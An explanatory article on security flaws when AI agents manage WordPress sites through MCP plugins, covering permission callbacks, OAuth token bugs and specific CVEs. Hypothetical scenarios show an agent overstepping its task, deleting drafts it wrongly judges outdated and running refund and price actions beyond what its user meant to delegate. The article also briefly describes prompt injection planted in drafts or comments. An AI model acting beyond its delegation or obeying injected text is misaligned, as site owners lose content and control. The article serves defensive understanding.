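# Security failures when AI agents can call content-management plugins

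## How an AI agent acts on a website through its plugins

A content-management system (CMS) is software for running a website without writing its code. When an editor submits an article through a form, the CMS stores the text in a database and builds the page that visitors see. WordPress is the most widely used CMS. As of December 2025, it ran more than 43% of all websites and had 60.5% of the CMS market, according to The Next Web's *WordPress.com lets AI agents write, publish, and manage your site* (2026).

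Over 2025 and 2026, WordPress's developers built an official way to connect a site to an AI agent, a language model that carries out a task by calling tools in several steps. A tool is one action that a server offers to an agent, such as editing a post, creating a user or changing a setting, and it has a name, a description and typed inputs. The site and the agent communicate through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets an agent's client program (a chat application such as Claude Desktop or a code editor such as Cursor) discover and call tools on a server. The site's owner types a request in ordinary language, and the agent chooses which tools to call.

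This can go wrong in several ways. A permission check may admit callers it should refuse. The agent's credential may grant far more access than the job needs, or it may leak. An agent may delete or overwrite something nobody meant it to touch, and text on the site itself may mislead the agent into following a stranger's instructions. Knowing how the process normally works makes it easier to see where each fault occurs.

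### Plugins, roles and capabilities

WordPress does fairly little on its own, so site owners add plugins, which are third-party code that provides features such as a shop, a contact form or a booking calendar. WordPress doesn't isolate plugins from each other the way a phone's operating system isolates apps. It runs their code in the same program as its own, with access to the same database and files.

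Once a site owner switches on a WordPress plugin, its code legitimately runs on the server with the same power an attacker gains by getting code to run there. Search Engine Journal's *WordPress 7.1.5 Security Release Fixes 18 Vulnerabilities* lists changing files, writing to the database, creating administrator accounts and installing backdoors among the things attackers do with that power.

Each account on the site has a role that limits what its user can do. A role is a named set of capabilities, and each capability is a right to do one kind of thing. Subscribers can read the site and edit their own profiles. Contributors can write drafts but not publish them. Authors can publish and edit only their own posts, while editors can change or delete anyone's. Administrators can do all of this, and only they can change settings, install plugins and create users.

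These limits apply only where code checks them. WordPress's internal function for deleting a post does not check who started the request, so the code that calls it must first check whether the current user has the right capability. If a plugin's author leaves out that check, anyone who can reach the code can delete the post. Most of what follows about permissions stems from this arrangement, in which the plugin has full power and its own author writes the checks that limit it.

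### Abilities and the MCP Adapter

WordPress 6.9, released in December 2025, gave that check a standard place by introducing the Abilities API, a central registry of actions. Each registered action is called an ability. According to the developer note for the release (WordPress, 2025), a plugin must supply a name and description, schemas for the input and output, the code that runs, and a permission callback, which is a function that decides before an action runs whether the caller may run it. One of the note's examples counts the published posts on a site. It takes the type of post as text and returns a whole number, and its permission callback requires only the capability to read, which every subscriber has.

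The developers made the callback compulsory while the API was still a separate package, according to the change list on WordPress' *Abilities API* page. A plugin can no longer leave it out by accident, but it can still register a callback that returns "yes" to everybody. A later section covers plugins whose callbacks had this flaw or subtler ones.

AI agents connect to the registry through the MCP Adapter, a plugin from the same project that turns abilities into MCP tools. Nothing in the registry itself is specific to AI. When an owner installs the adapter, it sets up a server with three general tools, which WordPress Developer Blog's *From Abilities to AI Agents* describes as a layered approach. The "discover" tool lists the available abilities, the "get info" tool returns an ability's description and schemas, and the "execute" tool runs an ability by name. An agent connected to a site with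 70 abilities therefore sees three tools rather than 70. However, if a client program asks for consent tool by tool, its user will see the same name, "execute", for reading the site's title and for deleting a page.

Abilities are private by default, and a plugin's author makes one appear in the list by setting a flag in the code that registers it. At first, each route into the site had its own flag. WordPress 7.1 added a general flag, "public", which covers both agents and the REST API (the web addresses through which programs read and change a site's content). A more specific setting still overrides it.

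According to the WordPress 7.1 notes, the exposure flag controls whether a client program can find an ability, while the permission callback controls whether the caller may run it. Hiding an ability therefore does not protect it, and exposing it should not make it less secure.

The flag protects the site's owner less than the term "opt-in" suggests, because the developer is the one who opts in. An owner who updates a plugin may expose new abilities to agents without choosing to. A plugin can also bypass the flag by setting up its own MCP server and listing its abilities there, which makes each one a tool directly. However, InstaWP's *wordpress mcp adapter review*, from a hosting company that sells a competing product, found that a fresh installation exposes only the three general tools and three read-only abilities.

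### One harmless call, step by step

In the developer blog's example, a user types "Get the site info from my WordPress site" into Claude Desktop. Answering that request involves several decisions about trust.

Before the user types anything, the site's owner has to choose whose rights the agent will have. To connect the client program to a site on the public internet, the owner puts the site's address, a username and an application password into a settings file on their own computer. An application password is a separate WordPress password for a program, and it carries all the rights of the user who created it. The blog's sample settings use an administrator's account, so an owner who copies them gives the agent all of an administrator's rights. Further down, the same post advises creating a dedicated user with limited capabilities.

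The client program then connects, fetches the list of tools (here the three general ones), and passes their names and descriptions to the model. The model compares the request with the descriptions and calls "discover". The user is relying on the model to choose the action that fits the request, and on the client program, which may or may not ask the user before it sends the call.

The call travels to the site as a web request with the username and application password attached. WordPress checks the password, finds the account and then treats the request as that user's. Because the password proves only that the sender holds it, a thief with a copy of the settings file could send the same request and be identified as the same user.

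By default, the adapter's own entrance check requires only that the caller be logged in, according to WordPress' *MCP Adapter* documentation, so even a subscriber passes. WordPress planned it this way from the start. Its 2025 outline of the project, also called *MCP Adapter*, relied on application passwords to identify the caller and on capabilities to determine what the caller may do. Such a light check is safe only if every permission callback behind it is sound.

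"Discover" returns the visible abilities. The model finds one called "get site info" and calls "execute" with that name. This second request goes through the same identification as the first. WordPress (2026) sets out the next steps in its note on execution in 7.1. WordPress fills in default values, checks the input against the schema, and calls the permission callback. If the callback returns "no", the call ends with an error. Otherwise the ability's code runs, and WordPress checks the output against its schema before returning it.

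The schema check catches a word where a number belongs or a field that does not exist, but it cannot catch a valid number that identifies the wrong post.

Version 7.1 also adds hooks that let other plugins intervene in this sequence. One runs after the permission callback and can change its result. WordPress warns developers that a plugin returning "yes" there overrides the ability's own refusal. Another runs at the start and can return a result before any checks happen; it is intended for uses such as caching, maintenance and approval workflows. The danger is a developer's mistake, since a malicious plugin could already do anything these hooks allow. The permission hook runs for every ability on the site, so a plugin meant to relax the rule for one ability will relax it for all of them if its author forgets to check the ability's name.

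WordPress (2026) describes another hook in version 7.1 that fires on every call, including those that a permission check then refuses. A security plugin can use it to log calls, but the raw input may contain passwords or personal data.

The code for "get site info" collects the site's details and returns them through the adapter and the client program to the model, which writes a reply for the user. Returning data to the model involves another decision about trust, because whatever the site returns becomes part of the text the model is working from. A site's title is harmless because an administrator wrote it, but a comment or a draft may come from anybody and may contain prompt injection, which is text that the agent follows as if it were its user's instruction.

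WordPress' *Merge Proposal* for further core abilities puts protection against prompt injection out of scope. Abilities return stored data unchanged, and agents must treat it as data, not as instructions. That is reasonable for a CMS, but it leaves the model and its client program solely responsible for the protection.

Developers who run a test site on their own machine can skip the password. The client program starts WordPress's command-line tool and specifies which user to act as, so security depends on who can access the machine.

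### From reading to writing

WordPress 6.9 shipped with three read-only abilities, which return information about the site, the current user and the server. Shortly before that, in November 2025, version 0.3.0 aligned the adapter with the Abilities API (WordPress, *Release announcement*, 2025). The adapter remains a separate download, and WordPress' package listing showed version 0.7.2 by early December 2026.

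WordPress 7.0, released in 2026, mostly added ways for plugins to call AI models, rather than for AI agents to call plugins. WordPress (2026) introduces the AI Client, which gives plugins a common way to send requests to an AI model through whichever providers the administrators have set up on a new Connectors screen. As a result, a site may now hold API keys, which are secrets used to identify and bill an account at an outside service. The release also extended abilities to actions that run in the user's browser, through a JavaScript counterpart that WordPress (2026) documents separately.

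Version 7.1 came out on 19 August 2026, according to WP Kama's *WordPress 7.1 Release*. The core team had hoped to include three more abilities in it, for reading settings, content and users. It argued that several projects were already writing their own versions of "fetch a post", and that one reviewed version would be safer than many unreviewed ones. Under the team's cautious design, settings and post types would have to opt in, and an ability would leave out sensitive fields unless the current user had the right to see them. The abilities missed the release, and WordPress' *Abilities API component* page lists them as unfinished work carried over to 7.2.

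These abilities appear in WordPress 7.2 under new names. WP Trend Watcher's *WordPress 7.2 Release Planning and Gutenberg 24.5 Updates* (2026) lists the core team's 24 November note on them. TecAdmin's *WordPress 7.2* (2026) reports finding them on a site running the fourth release candidate, where they brought the total of core abilities to six. The final version is due on 8 December 2026, according to the schedule WordPress (2026) published with the first beta.

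The list of unfinished work also held tickets for managing content and updating settings, and neither is among the six. An early proposal in the WordPress issue tracker had deliberately left out deleting posts or users, and asked what safeguards, such as a trash or an undo, such actions would need. So at the end of 2026 none of WordPress's own abilities changes anything on a site. (An agent with an application password can still write through the older REST API, if its client program knows how.)

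Search Engine Journal's *WordPress 7.2 Arrives Dec. 8* reports that WordPress also withdrew the Secrets API, a planned store for plugins' credentials, from version 7.2 on 17 November. *WordPress 7.3 Agentic Web Plan* (Dubey, 2026) describes a plan to add MCP and OAuth in version 7.3. OAuth is a standard that lets users approve a program's access without giving it a password.

Write access therefore comes from plugins, and a single plugin can add many abilities. *Enable Abilities for MCP* registers 71 in 16 categories, including writing content, running a WooCommerce shop and managing code snippets. The owner can switch each one on or off, which gives more control than the developer's flag. But the review that the core team wants for its own few abilities does not cover these.

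### WordPress.com and Drupal

WordPress.com is a hosted service, so the company Automattic runs the software and customers only manage their sites. It added agent access faster than the free WordPress software did. Automattic let agents read sites in October 2025, added OAuth in January 2026 and let agents write on 20 March 2026, with 19 new operations on posts, pages, comments, categories, tags and media.

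Customers switch on the operations they want for each site. The user's role still applies, so an agent working for a contributor can draft posts but not publish them. Before it changes anything, the agent describes its plan and asks for approval, and new posts start as drafts. Posts, pages, comments and media that an agent deletes stay in the trash for 30 days, but deleting categories and tags is permanent and requires an extra warning first. The Next Web calls the approval model the centrepiece of the announcement. A confirmation step makes an action wait until a person approves it. Its reliability depends on which program enforces it, which the section on deletions discusses.

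Drupal, another open-source CMS, works much like WordPress but calls its plugins modules. Its roles are bundles of permissions. A module's code also runs inside the site's own program, and the module's author decides which permission each action requires, so the same kind of mistake is possible.

### A site with 400 posts

Suppose a small magazine has a WordPress site with 400 posts, including drafts. Its owner has installed the MCP Adapter and a plugin whose abilities can list, read, edit and delete posts. An employee with the editor role has connected an agent through an application password and asks it to remove the outdated drafts.

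The agent calls "discover" and finds the abilities it needs. It runs one to list the drafts, another to read them, and a third to delete each draft it judges outdated. Each deletion passes all of the site's checks. The password is genuine, the user is logged in, the input is a valid post number, and an editor has the capability to delete other people's posts.

The checks cannot establish whether a draft is outdated, so the model has to judge from a date and some text. An article that a colleague has been working on since spring may look abandoned. The checks also do not determine what "remove" means. If the plugin moves posts to the trash, the editor has 30 days to notice a mistake, but if it deletes them outright, the editor needs a backup to restore them. An ability that accepts any post number can delete published articles as well as drafts.

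A careless permission callback could let a subscriber give the same order. If the settings file contains an administrator's password, the agent could reach user accounts as well as posts. And if an outside contributor wrote one of the drafts, the agent will read everything in it, including any text addressed to the agent.

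## Permission checks that let the wrong callers in

When a tool call arrives, the site must check whether the caller may reach the endpoint, the web address that accepts such calls. It must also check whether the caller may use the action named in the call, such as deleting a post, and whether the caller may use it on the specific object, meaning the particular post, user account or setting.

The same person often has permission for one request but not another. An author at the magazine should be able to connect an agent and use it to edit posts, but only their own. If the plugin checks only whether the author may connect, the author can also change the site's settings. If it also checks whether the author may edit posts, but not which ones, the author can still rewrite a colleague's article.

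### AI Engine: a token that kept nobody out

AI Engine is a plugin that adds chatbots and other AI features to WordPress. In 2025 its developer, Jordy Meow, gave it an MCP server so that agents such as Claude could manage the site. In versions 2.8.0 to 2.8.3, anyone with an account on the site could use that server. Wordfence, the security company that found the flaw (CVE-2025-5071), scored it 8.8 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale, in *100,000 WordPress Sites Affected by Privilege Escalation via MCP in AI Engine* (2025).

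The server's tools could create and update users, change settings, and edit or delete posts and comments. A user with the lowest role, subscriber, could therefore make himself an administrator and then upload a plugin with a backdoor or redirect the site's visitors elsewhere.

The fault was in a few lines of the plugin's permission callback, which WordPress called for each request. The callback first checked whether the caller was logged in and stored the answer as a provisional result. It then passed that result through a filter, a WordPress mechanism that lets other code change a value before anything uses it. If a site had nothing attached to that filter, the result stayed the same and the callback let in every logged-in user.

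Owners could also set a bearer token, a secret string that admits whoever presents it. If they did, the plugin attached a second function to the filter that compared the token in the request with the stored one. If they matched, the function returned "yes". If the caller had sent no token, it returned the result it had started with, which for a logged-in subscriber was already "yes".

The token function could only overturn a refusal, so it never blocked a caller who had already been allowed in. An owner who set a token added a second way in and left the first one open, probably believing that the token was now required. In the code that Wordfence published, the function acted only on a matching token, so a wrong token had the same effect as no token. One line did refuse every caller, but it applied only when the owner had set no token, and in that case the plugin never attached the function.

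There was no second check behind the endpoint, so a subscriber who got through could use the tools for creating users and changing settings just as an administrator could. NVD's *CVE-2025-5071 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, classifies the flaw as "Incorrect Authorization", a category for software that checks permissions but does so incorrectly.

Meow's patch, version 2.8.4, changed both functions. The provisional verdict now depends on whether the caller is an administrator. If the owner has set a token, the token function now rejects any non-administrator who sends no token or the wrong one. The plugin still relies on one strict check at the endpoint instead of separate checks on each tool, so the security of every tool depends on that check staying correct. AI Engine 3.4.9 later had another fault at the same point, in how it handled OAuth tokens (described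 in Vulners' *CVE-2026-8719*). The next section covers it with the other token problems.

Wordfence found the flaw on 21 May 2025 and wrote to Meow the same day. He answered within an hour and released the patch on 18 June. From 22 May, Wordfence's paying customers had a firewall rule that blocked the dangerous requests unless they came from an existing administrator, so the firewall applied the check that the plugin lacked. Users of the free firewall didn't get the rule until 21 June. By then the patch had been out for three days, and anyone could have compared the old code with the new to find the flaw.

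The flaw was critical only on sites whose owner had switched on the plugin's Dev Tools and then its MCP module, which is off by default. The 100,000 in Wordfence's headline counts installations of the plugin, and Wordfence does not estimate how many had the module running. The attacker also needed an account, which is easy to get on a shop or membership site where anyone can register, but hard to get on a site with five staff logins.

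Like AI Engine's, the official MCP Adapter's entrance check tests only whether the caller is logged in, though a developer can replace it with one that looks at roles, capabilities or API keys, as ilsoftware.it's *WordPress apre le sue funzioni agli agenti AI con MCP Adapter* explains. This default is defensible in the adapter because each ability behind it has its own permission callback. AI Engine's tools had no such callbacks, so an attacker who passed the login check could take over the site.

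### Royal MCP: tools that skipped the second question

Royal MCP, a plugin built only to connect agents to a site, had about 3,000 active installations at the end of May 2026. Its page in the WordPress plugin directory, *Royal MCP*, now lists 85 tools for WordPress itself and 120 for other plugins such as WooCommerce and Elementor. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-40775* (2026) records that, up to version 1.4.2, the plugin's endpoint let in callers who had not logged in.

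Alessandro Greco and Giovanbattista Ianni of the University of Calabria found the later flaw, CVE-2026-10750, which the vulnerability database WPScan published on 10 June 2026. According to WPScan's *Royal MCP < 1.4.26* (2026), the plugin authenticated the caller's token but then ran most of its tools without checking the user's capabilities. A subscriber could read private content, list all the site's users with their roles, and create, change or delete other people's posts.

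Authentication establishes who the caller is, and authorisation decides what that caller may do. Royal MCP did the first properly here but mostly left out the second. The two are easy to confuse, and the plugin's page still encourages the confusion. It lists "Security" as what sets Royal MCP apart from its rivals, and the first reason given is that other plugins have no authentication while Royal MCP requires a key for every session. That is a real difference, but requiring a key does not limit what subscribers can do if their keys work on everything.

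Version 1.4.26 added a capability check to each of the content, user, comment and integration tools. It also made the tools check the post status a caller requests, such as draft or private, against a list of permitted values. Unlike a list of forbidden values, this blocks any status the developer overlooked.

The flaw scores 8.1 because, according to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-10750* (2026), an entry in a security company's vulnerability tracker, an attacker needs only network access and a low-privileged account, with no cooperation from another user, and can seriously harm the confidentiality and integrity of the site's data. As of 12 November 2026, OffSeq had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, though it notes that this doesn't prove the flaw safe. With so few installations, the lack of known exploitation isn't surprising.

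Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-10750* (2026) shows that WPScan reserved the CVE number on 3 June and published the record on 1 July. WPScan's advisory was already public for the three weeks before that, but owners relying on scanners that read only CVE records would have received no alert.

Upgrading fixes the vulnerability but doesn't undo anything a subscriber may already have done with it. *CVE-2026-10750*, from the security vendor SentinelOne, advises site owners to replace the MCP tokens after upgrading, review recent content changes, restrict open registration and remove unused subscriber accounts.

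With 200 tools, a developer has to remember the permission check 200 times, and again for each new tool. The Abilities API makes this easier to get right because every route to an action passes through one permission callback. Before it, a plugin might check the same action differently in different places. Anukasha Singh, an engineer at the security company miniOrange, gives an example in the slides for a conference talk (Singh, in *AI Governance & Policy Enforcement for Abilities API*). Creating a shop coupon from the admin screen requires the general right to manage WooCommerce, but creating one through the REST API requires the narrower right to edit coupons. It is hard to tell which the developer meant.

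A permission check can also exist and be applied consistently but still be too broad. In another of Singh's examples, a made-up scenario, a shop manager named Sarah connects an agent so that it can create coupons. The site has three abilities, for coupons, refunds and prices, and all three require the right to manage WooCommerce. Sarah asks the agent to get the store ready for the spring sale, and it runs all three. Each check was correct, since Sarah is allowed to do all of these things by hand, but the capability covered more than she wanted to delegate. Singh recommends assigning abilities to each agent separately. Her employer works in access management, so she has an interest in that answer, but it does address a real gap, because WordPress's roles are based on people's jobs and an agent usually has only one task.

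### One post, one account, one setting

WordPress has two capabilities whose names differ by one letter. `edit_posts` is the general right to write and edit posts, which every contributor has because contributors need to write drafts. `edit_post` applies to a single post, and code checks it by passing that post's number. WordPress then decides whether to allow the edit based on who wrote the post, whether it is already public, and the user's role.

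If an ability takes a post ID and new text, and its permission callback checks only for `edit_posts`, a contributor can send the ID of a front-page article and replace its text. The request passes both the schema check and the permission callback, and no later step checks the contributor's rights.

The repair is short because WordPress passes the permission callback the same input as the code that will run. *Add Abilities to Your Plugin* (Dubey, 2026), a tutorial tested on WordPress 7.1.2, gives an example ability that returns a summary of one post. Its callback checks whether the current user may read that post. Dubey names an overly broad callback as the easy mistake in writing an ability.

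Two correct checks can still leak information if they run in the wrong order. If a tool looks up the post before checking the caller's rights, an unauthorized caller can learn which posts exist, because the tool returns "no such post" for some IDs and "not allowed" for others. Royal MCP's version 1.4.31 put the capability check first in its tool for deleting posts. An example in WordPress' *PHP reference* for the Abilities API has a mild form of the same problem. Any logged-in user may ask whether a post is published, and the error for a post that doesn't exist differs from the error for one that isn't public. The leak is tiny, but at a magazine with an embargoed story it might still reveal that a draft exists.

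Permission to edit a user account must also be distinguished from permission to edit every field in it. Subscribers may edit their own profiles, so they correctly pass a check for permission to edit their accounts. But the account record also holds the user's role, and a tool that accepts the whole record after that one check lets subscribers promote themselves. Changing a role therefore needs a separate check for a right that only administrators have.

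Settings are the most dangerous case. WordPress keeps most of its settings in one database table as pairs of names and values, so an ability that accepts any name and value can change every setting in that table. Two of them control whether strangers can register and what role new accounts receive. A caller who can change both can open registration and make every new account an administrator. Permission to change any setting therefore amounts to administrator access.

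WordPress's PHP reference includes an example ability that accepts any setting's name and requires `manage_options`, the capability to change settings, which only administrators have by default. This check is correct for people, since it gives nobody a right they lacked, but it lets the agent change every setting. If a developer copies the example and loosens the required capability so that editors can change the site's tagline, editors will be able to change every other setting too.

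A safer design limits which settings an ability can access, whoever calls it. The core team has proposed but not shipped a settings ability. The plan in the WordPress issue tracker requires `manage_options` and refuses any setting whose developer has not marked it as open to abilities. Royal MCP's tool works only if an administrator has switched it on, and it accepts only settings on a short list (the site's name, its date format and a few others, unless a plugin or the owner adds more). It also refuses any setting on a permanent list of forbidden names, which is useful because the permitted list can grow. The developers did not add the default role for new accounts to the forbidden list until version 1.4.40.

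### Callbacks that always return "yes"

The WordPress function `__return_true` always returns true. If a developer uses it as a permission callback, every caller who reaches that check passes. For a REST API route, this means anyone on the internet, and for an ability exposed through the MCP Adapter's default server, it means anyone with an account on the site.

`__return_true` is a suitable permission callback for some actions. The first example of an ability in WordPress's PHP reference uses it, and that ability returns the site's name, tagline and address, which any visitor can read on the home page. A contact form's route also has to be open, because the form must accept messages from strangers. The callback suits an action that the developer would be content to let anonymous visitors run as often as they like.

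Other uses come from haste or a wrong assumption. Developers may start from that first example, replace the code that runs and keep the permission callback. They may open the check while testing and forget to close it. Or they may assume that something else checks callers, such as the server's own login or the flag that hides an ability from clients.

Part of the reason is how WordPress came to require a permission callback. For years, any REST API route without one was public. If a developer typed "permissions_callback" instead of "permission_callback", WordPress ignored the unknown name and opened the route. In 2020, a contributor pointed out on the WordPress issue tracker that this misspelling is easy to make and hard to spot in review (rmccue, in *Trigger _doing_it_wrong for dangerous REST API endpoint option*).

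He wanted a warning for the misspelling only, because warning about every missing callback would produce too many notices. TimothyBlynJacobs, the contributor who wrote the final change, was undecided at first. He had hoped that a similar problem the year before would be the last. But it had happened again, a missing callback could be a serious security hole, and other misspellings were just as easy to make, so he chose to warn about every route without a callback. Somebody then suggested delaying the warning by one release so that developers could prepare. Jacobs replied that developers who don't read the announcements would be no better prepared a release later.

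The discussion also settled what a developer should write for a route that is meant to be open. One proposal was to accept a bare `true`, but rmccue objected that a programming mistake could produce that value, and `__return_true` already existed. Make WordPress Core's *REST API changes in WordPress 5.5* (2020) announced that a route without a permission callback would still work and remain public, but would trigger a notice naming `__return_true` as the callback for intentionally public routes.

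This change was sensible, but it had a side effect. The notice contains the code a developer can use to silence it. The result is as open as before but now looks deliberate. A reviewer can at least search a plugin's code for the function's name, which is much easier than finding an omission.

Download Monitor, a plugin that counts file downloads, had three REST API routes that gave access to reports and used `__return_true` as their permission callback. Plugin Vulnerabilities (2022), a service that checks plugins for its customers, found that the developer's first fix had left all three callbacks unchanged. After the service told the developer, a second fix corrected them.

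For abilities, WordPress went further than a notice and made the permission callback compulsory. In version 7.2, according to the source code in WordPress' *abilities-api.php*, a developer can list required capabilities, and WordPress checks each of them before it runs the callback. If the list has at least one entry, the callback is optional.

For many abilities that is an improvement, because a list of names leaves less room for error than a function. But a list only covers whether the caller may perform a type of action. It cannot express "may edit this post", and the documentation tells developers to put any check that depends on the input in the callback. An ability that edits posts, lists `edit_posts` and has no callback will register without an error and have the fault described above. WordPress also doesn't enforce the new requirements when a plugin supplies its own class of ability,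 which is a way for programmers to replace the standard behaviour.

### Five actions at the magazine

Suppose the magazine lets readers register so that they can comment. It now has 917 accounts: one administrator, two editors, four authors, ten contributors and 900 subscribers. Its plugin now offers five actions through the MCP Adapter, which accepts requests from any logged-in user. For each action, the table compares a check that a hurried developer might write with a correct one.

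| Action | Too-broad check | Who gets in | Correct check | Who gets in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a draft | Is the user logged in? | All 917 | May the user read this post? | The administrator, both editors and the person who wrote it |
| Edit a post | Does the user have `edit_posts`? | 17 people, for any post | May the user edit this post? | The administrator and editors for any post; authors for their own; contributors for their own until publication |
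| Delete a post | Always "yes" | All 917, for any post | May the user delete this post? | The same people as for editing |
| Change a user's role | May the user edit this profile? | All 917, each on their own account | May the user change roles? | The administrator |
| Change a setting | May the user edit other people's posts? | The administrator and both editors, for any setting | Does the user have `manage_options`, and is the setting on the permitted list? | The administrator, for listed settings only |

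The check for editing a post is the hardest of the broad ones to spot in review, because it tests for a real capability related to editing posts and does keep out the 900 subscribers. Only the contributors and authors can misuse it, so a developer who tests with a subscriber's account will see a refusal and conclude that the check works.

The check for changing a setting may be the worst, even though it admits only three people, because an editor who can write any setting can become an administrator.

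The administrator passes all ten checks. Developers normally work on a test site as its administrator, so nothing they do there will show any difference between the second column and the fourth. They have to log in with at least two less privileged accounts, so that one can try to change the other's posts.

### If the agent is trusted

A site owner might reasonably think that only one agent connects to the site, that it does what its user asks because the owner set it up, and that careful permission checks are therefore unnecessary.

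A site has no way to let in only the agent. An MCP endpoint is a web address that accepts messages in a published format, and any program can write such a message, with or without a language model. The subscriber in the AI Engine case needed no agent. An agent's good judgment therefore offers no protection against requests from other programs. On the WordPress Developer Blog, WordPress's developers advise plugin authors to treat MCP clients as part of the application's exposed surface, because those clients act as logged-in users. Each ability should check the minimum capability that its job requires, and anything that deletes content should avoid `__return_true`.

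The argument is stronger for a test site on a developer's own machine, where the client program starts WordPress directly and no request comes in over the network. But plugins move from test sites to public ones without changes to their callbacks.

Permission checks cannot prevent an agent running under an administrator's account from making a mistake, because the account passes every check. An owner can restrict the agent by connecting it through an account with fewer permissions, as the Developer Blog recommends for production sites, but this works only if the checks do. An owner who gave an agent a subscriber's account under Royal MCP 1.4.25 would have believed that it could do little more than read, when it could have run most of the plugin's tools, including those that delete other people's posts.

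## Access tokens that carry an administrator's rights

A capability check tests whether the current user is allowed to perform an action, so WordPress must identify that user before the check runs. It identifies a person in a browser by their login cookie. An agent's client program instead sends a credential with each request, and code must match that credential to a user account.

When a request uses an application password, WordPress's own code determines which user the request runs as. When it uses a bearer token, the plugin that issued the token does so, usually by calling a WordPress function that sets the current user for the rest of the request. That function accepts any account's ID and doesn't check whether the caller has a right to it. If a plugin passes it an administrator's ID, the capability checks that follow will succeed, however carefully their developers wrote them.

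A token can be valid, meaning the site issued it and it hasn't expired, and still grant the wrong permissions. Three plugins had this problem in 2026, each for a different reason.

### How the OAuth flow should run

Suppose an editor at the magazine wants to connect a chat program to the site. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the revision of 28 July, sets out how this should work. The program first calls the site without a token. The site refuses, and its reply points to the authorisation server, the software that signs users in and issues tokens. On a WordPress site, the plugin that offers the tools often does this job too. The rest of the flow has four steps:

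1. The program registers. It supplies its name and a return address, where the browser will go after the editor has approved, and it receives an identifier. With open registration (the specification's term is Dynamic Client Registration), any program can do this without a login, because a site can't know in advance which programs its users will want.
2. The editor approves. The program opens the site's approval page in a browser, where the editor has to be logged in to WordPress. The page should show which program wants access and where the browser will go next. If the editor agrees, the site sends the browser to the return address with a one-time code.
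3. The site issues a token. The program exchanges the code for an access token, and the site stores the editor's user ID with it. The program must also send a secret whose fingerprint it supplied before the approval, so somebody who merely intercepts the code can't use it.
4. The program calls tools. It sends the token with every request. The site looks the token up, makes the editor the current user, and checks whether that user may do what the call requests.

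A token can also have scopes, which are labels that limit it to certain kinds of action, such as reading. Scopes can only take rights away. A "read" scope on an editor's token prevents it from deleting posts, but a "delete users" scope should have no effect, because editors can't delete users.

The MCP specification makes authorisation optional for servers and leaves the inner workings of the authorisation server to its developers. The author of a WordPress plugin therefore writes the code for all four steps.

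### MountDev AI MCP Connector: approval without a login

Wordfence (2026) published a flaw in MountDev AI MCP Connector as CVE-2026-15015 on 22 July and scored it 9.8 out of 10. An attacker with no account on the site could register their own program, give their own server as the return address and complete the approval step without an administrator. The plugin then gave the attacker a token for an administrator's account, with access to all of the plugin's tools and, through them, the site's content, users and settings.

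Open registration gives a program an identifier but no rights, so it wasn't the fault in itself, and AI Engine offers it too. But it lets a stranger reach the approval page with a program they control, so the site's safety depends on requiring a login and consent there, and MountDev's plugin required neither.

Version 1.6.2 fixes the flaw. An approval step like this needs to refuse visitors who aren't logged in, take the user ID from the login rather than a default, and issue a code only after that user has submitted the consent form.

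### AI Copilot: a token with no user

AI Copilot before version 1.5.4 issued tokens without tying them to a WordPress user, and it treated every valid token as an administrator's session. The security company Rapid7 (2026) describes the flaw in its entry on CVE-2026-9810. An attacker without an account could complete the public OAuth flow and then create users or raise their roles. This flaw also scored 9.8.

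If a token isn't tied to a user, the fourth step has nothing to check. The plugin's tools need a current user, but the token doesn't supply one, so the plugin used an administrator's rights for everybody.

This would have been a fault even without an attacker. A contributor who connected a chat program for help with drafts would have given it an administrator's rights. Removing the contributor's account later wouldn't have changed what the token could do, because the token wasn't tied to the account.

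### AI Engine 3.4.9: the right user and no capability check

AI Engine tied its tokens to the correct users. Version 3.4.9, released on 12 May 2026, added OAuth with open registration so that Claude Desktop and similar programs could connect without a shared bearer token, according to AI Engine's *Changelog* (2026). A subscriber could log in, approve a program and receive a token for their own account. This was harmless in itself, since a subscriber's token should carry only a subscriber's rights.

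According to Wordfence's *AI Engine 3.4.9* (2026), the plugin's MCP server accepted tool calls with any valid OAuth token, without checking that the token's user was an administrator. The tools still made no checks of their own, so a subscriber could use the user-editing tool to become an administrator. This flaw is CVE-2026-8719.

AI Engine's score is 8.8, a full point below the other two. Its published rating differs from AI Copilot's in only one of the scoring formula's eight inputs, the privileges an attacker needs beforehand. Exploiting AI Copilot required no account, while exploiting AI Engine required a subscriber's account, which anyone can create on a site with open registration.

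Meow released the fix, version 3.5.0, on 16 May, the day Wordfence disclosed the flaw. ZeroPath's *Brief Summary* (2026), which the security company labels as AI-generated, describes how the new code checks for administrator rights before it shows the approval page, when the user submits the form, and each time a program uses a token. The changelog confirms that approval and token validation now require an administrator.

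The check at each use matters most because a token that a subscriber obtained between 12 and 16 May would have kept working after the update if Meow had corrected only the approval page. Instead, the token stopped working as soon as the site upgraded. The check also blocks the token when an administrator approves a program and later loses the role.

ZeroPath calls the exposure significant because of the plugin's installation count. That count overstates the exposure even more than it did in 2025, because the flawed version was current for only four days.

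### Was AI Engine 2.8.4 open to the same attack?

Wordfence lists 3.4.9 as the only affected version, but very similar code appeared eleven months earlier in version 2.8.4, the June 2025 patch that stopped subscribers from using the MCP server (CVE-2025-5071). Wordfence printed the patched function in full. Its branch for OAuth tokens looks up the token, sets the current user to the token's owner and returns "yes", with no capability check. The line that sets the user is the same one ZeroPath quotes from 3.4.9.

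Wordfence's *AI Engine 2.8.4* (2025) describes a different flaw in that version's OAuth code, CVE-2025-6238. The plugin didn't check the return address, so an attacker could have a user's authorization code sent to their own server and exchange it for a token. Meow fixed this in 2.8.5 by no longer loading the OAuth code. The branch can't run without that code, and the changelog lists OAuth as a new feature of 3.4.9, which accounts for the versions in between.

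The reason the list leaves out 2.8.4 is less clear. The code Wordfence published shows how that version accepted tokens but not how it issued them. If its approval page accepted only administrators, subscribers couldn't get tokens and the missing check did little harm. If the page accepted any logged-in user, as in 3.4.9, then 2.8.4 had the same vulnerability. The advisories don't establish which users the page accepted.

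They also don't establish whether Meow brought back the old code in 2026 or wrote new code. The matching line is only weak evidence of reuse, since it is the ordinary way to set a user in WordPress. The answer makes little difference to site owners, since anyone still running 2.8.4 has to upgrade anyway because of the return-address flaw.

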